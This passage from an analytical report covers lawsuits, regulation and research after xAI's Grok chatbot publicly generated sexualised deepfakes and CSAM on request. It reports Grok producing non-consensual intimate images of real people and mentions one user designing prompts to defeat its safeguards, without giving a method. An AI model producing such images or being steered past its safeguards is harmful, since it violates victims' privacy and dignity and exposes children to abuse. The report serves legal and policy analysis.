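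The companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A court in Richmond, where Virginia filed its case, has already rejected that defence at an early stage of another consumer-protection suit, against TikTok. The Virginia Attorney General's *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok’s Request to Dismiss Case* reports that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the state's claims. That ruling decided only that the case could continue. Virginia's position against Grok looks stronger in one respect, because Grok makes the pictures itself, while TikTok mostly hosts other people's videos.

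### Baltimore's suit and the attorneys general's letter

Baltimore had used much the same approach eight months earlier. Insurance Journal (2026) described it as the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), filed on 24 March, the city alleges that the companies marketed Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant when it was neither safe nor properly controlled. The city seeks civil penalties, restitution, the return of gains and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

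Baltimore argues that X's rules were deceptive because they banned non-consensual sexual content while the company's own chatbot, Grok, was making and posting it. The city also says Grok exercised "autonomous control" over the pictures rather than just passing on other people's material. That wording seems designed to get around Section 230. It may overstate Grok's independence, since a user had to ask for each edit, but Grok still produced the images.

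Before any state sued, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, they wanted the company to remove the images, act against the users responsible and let everyone on X control whether Grok could edit their content. Mondaq reported that the attorneys general acknowledged xAI's recent changes but asked for specifics. It also mentioned an investigation in Arizona and a cease-and-desist letter from California.

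The joint letter, which Virginia and Oregon both signed, was a request that xAI could legally ignore. But it could help a state show in court that later violations were willful, because a company that has received such a letter cannot easily claim it did not know about the problem.

Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January without waiting for a trial. A ban immediately cuts a company off from its users in that country, but it also stops everyone there from using the chatbot for harmless purposes.

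### The victims' lawsuits

Victims started suing within weeks. *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC*, a proposed class action, was filed in the federal court in San José on 23 January 2026. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, now with four plaintiffs. One posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found Grok's altered version on X the next day. Another says Grok posted at least six altered pictures of her in two days.

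The court has so far dealt with preliminary questions. The judge let the plaintiffs keep using pseudonyms. When KQED reported on the case, the judge had not decided whether to move it to Texas or pause it during related criminal proceedings. Since November 2024, a clause in X's terms of service has required users to sue in northern Texas. xAI says that three of the plaintiffs accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X, and that three judges in the San José court's district have already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI has not shown who saw which terms, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes.

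The clause is weaker against people who never agreed to it. The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to use X, says someone used Grok to sexualise photographs from her childhood. Anyone whose picture a stranger uploads could be in the same position.

xAI invoked the same clause against the writer Ashley St. Clair. When she sued over sexual images that Grok had made, xAI sued her in Texas for $75,000, arguing that she had agreed to bring disputes only there, according to KTVZ. Her lawyer said she had never heard of a defendant suing someone for giving notice of a lawsuit. Victims deciding whether to sue might reasonably worry that the company would seek money from them.

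Three Tennessee teenagers brought another proposed class action in March. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) said xAI had responded to the scandal by charging for image generation and advertising "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit. Plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined in July, and the case now names Stability AI, another developer of image models, as well, according to Michigan Public (2026). The new plaintiffs say xAI's models were used to make CSAM and that the company gave the authorities too little information about an alleged perpetrator. As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on those claims.

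### xAI sues a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI filed its own lawsuit, against a man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleged that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to create CSAM, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that the company says he designed prompts to defeat its safeguards. It also mentions a claim against xAI in the High Court in London over whether a developer is responsible for what users make.

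Someone who deliberately makes CSAM deserves prosecution, and a civil suit may discourage others. But both the user and the company can be at fault, so the suit does not settle xAI's responsibility. It may help xAI's opponents, since xAI has alleged in court that a user got Grok to produce illegal images of children. If the man needed elaborate prompts, that would support the company's account of determined attackers, but it would not explain why Grok carried out simple requests in public.

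The table lists the main cases and investigations.

| Case or investigation | Last known status |
|---|---|
| European Commission: X and Grok | Pending |
| Ofcom: X and Grok | Apparently pending |
| Ofcom: Meta and Instagram Instants | Pending |
| French criminal investigation of Musk and X | Pending before investigating judges |
| Canadian Privacy Commissioner: X and xAI | Decided in June 2026: the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked |
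| Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX and others | Pending |
| Baltimore against X, xAI and SpaceX | Apparently pending |
| Proposed class action in San José | Pending; judge has allowed pseudonyms |
| Tennessee teenagers' proposed class action | Apparently pending |
| St. Clair and xAI against each other | Apparently pending |
| London High Court claim against xAI | Pending in July 2026 |
| xAI against a user | Apparently pending |

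### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, seven months before X added the edit button. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro explain that the act makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly once someone reports them.

The Act therefore applies after someone has published an image. It does not require a company to test an image generator or add a filter before launch. Someone has to find the image and report it before a platform has to remove it. Quick removal would still have helped the student whose reports to X went unanswered in January.

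Grok is also hard to place under a law that separates the person who publishes an image from the platform that hosts it, because when a user asked @Grok for an edit, the company's own account posted the result. Prosecutors could try to treat the user, the company or both as the publisher. The lawsuits by Virginia, Oregon and Baltimore won't settle who the publisher is, because they rely on consumer law.

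### The EU ban on nudification

The EU ban, sometimes called the "Grok amendment", applies to companies before they release a system. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make CSAM, and systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent.

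A ban on tools built only for undressing people would have missed every product in these cases. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording that goes further. A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market, also breaks the law if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
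- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

Those who merely use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

The wording fits the Grok case well. Press reports had made this kind of abuse foreseeable, and Reuters reporters easily reproduced sexualised edits, although many of those pictures may not have shown enough to fall under the law. A company can't avoid responsibility by declining to test, because the law covers foreseeable abuse whether or not the company measured it. According to Tech Policy Press, lawmakers expected safeguards including data cleaning, refusal training, output controls and abuse detection. Providers would need several layers, much like those OpenAI already describes.

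The ban is less clear about products that rarely fail. The quoted text does not set an acceptable failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether a product that lets through one forbidden picture in 200 hostile attempts "reliably" prevents them.

Read literally, the ban does not apply to the ordinary bikini edits that made up much of the abuse on X, because a bikini covers the intimate parts. It also exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of those parts or change any sexual activity shown. When someone edits a photo to put a woman in a bikini without her consent, the ban would probably apply only if the bikini were transparent.

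The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €7 billion. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. An undressing service with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000, so the ban threatens a large chatbot company far more than a small website built for abuse.

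Companies may not expect to pay penalties if countries are not ready to enforce the ban. The week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium has budgeted for enforcement, but its parliament has not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

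Some officials also doubted that Europe needed the ban. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thought existing laws, starting with the DSA, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Vergnolle, too, asks whether Europe should have enforced its existing rules vigorously before adding new ones. But the DSA covers platforms and search engines, so the ban offers a clearer way to act against an image generator with no social network attached.

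The laws differ mainly in whom they bind and when they apply:

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Before abuse, through risk assessment, and while the service runs |
| UK Online Safety Act | Online services | Before abuse, through risk assessment, and while the service runs |
| Virginia and Oregon consumer law | Businesses that deal with consumers | After a misleading claim or, on Oregon's argument, an unsafe launch |
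| Take It Down Act | People who publish NCII and platforms that host it | After publication |
| EU nudification ban | Providers, and users who intend to make such images | Before release and while the system is available |

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX warned investors about Grok's explicit modes before its June listing. In an October securities filing, it told them that Virginia was considering legal action, Stanciuc reported, so the November lawsuit was no surprise to the company.

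These disclosures prove that SpaceX had identified the risk, but they are weak evidence that the risk changed its decisions. Listed companies routinely disclose anything that might hurt them, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. Better evidence would be an internal decision to delay or redesign a feature because of its likely legal cost, and no such decision at xAI is public.

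### Whether abuse moves elsewhere

A common objection to all these measures is that people who want fake nudes will go to another tool. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who studied three websites for sharing sexual fakes from November 2024 to September 2025. During that period, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down because a service provider had dropped it.

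To estimate how much people would have posted otherwise, the researchers combined other pornographic sections of each website into a weighted average that had closely followed the section for fakes before April. They then estimated the effect by comparing that average with what people actually posted afterwards.

| Section | Average change in weekly posts compared with the prediction | Permutation p-value |
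|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 0.100 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | 737 more | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 0.167 |

The p-values measure how often a gap this unusual would appear if another section were treated as the affected one. With only ten sections to compare on 4chan, the lowest possible value was 0.100. In a sample of 1,000 original posts there, 86.1% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends.

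The study gives good reason to think that the law and the loss of one large site did not reduce this activity. It is weaker evidence that either event pushed people elsewhere. AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would increase posts in a section for AI fakes but not in most of the comparison sections. Posting on Website A also began to rise in March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline that month, but acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

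The results are also weak evidence of what happens when a mainstream chatbot refuses. The researchers studied forums where people already went to find sexual fakes, and saw no sign that anyone was removing the material. Many of Grok's users made only a few requests, often by replying to a post they had just seen. Some would have looked for another tool if Grok had refused, but it is hard to believe that all would have.

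The three increases also add up to only about 4,100 posts a week, while CCDH estimated that Grok published about 11,400 sexualised images an hour. The comparison is rough, because one forum post can contain many pictures and some of Grok's images showed invented or consenting people. Still, making the edits free and easy on a popular social network seems to have led to a great deal of abuse that would not otherwise have happened.

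Even when a user switches to another tool, the victim may be better off. A fake that someone makes with an obscure tool and keeps to himself is still a violation, but the victim's friends and followers don't find it under her own post. The objection is strongest for determined abusers, who can run an open image model on their own computers without safeguards. The EU can fine a company that releases such a model carelessly, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
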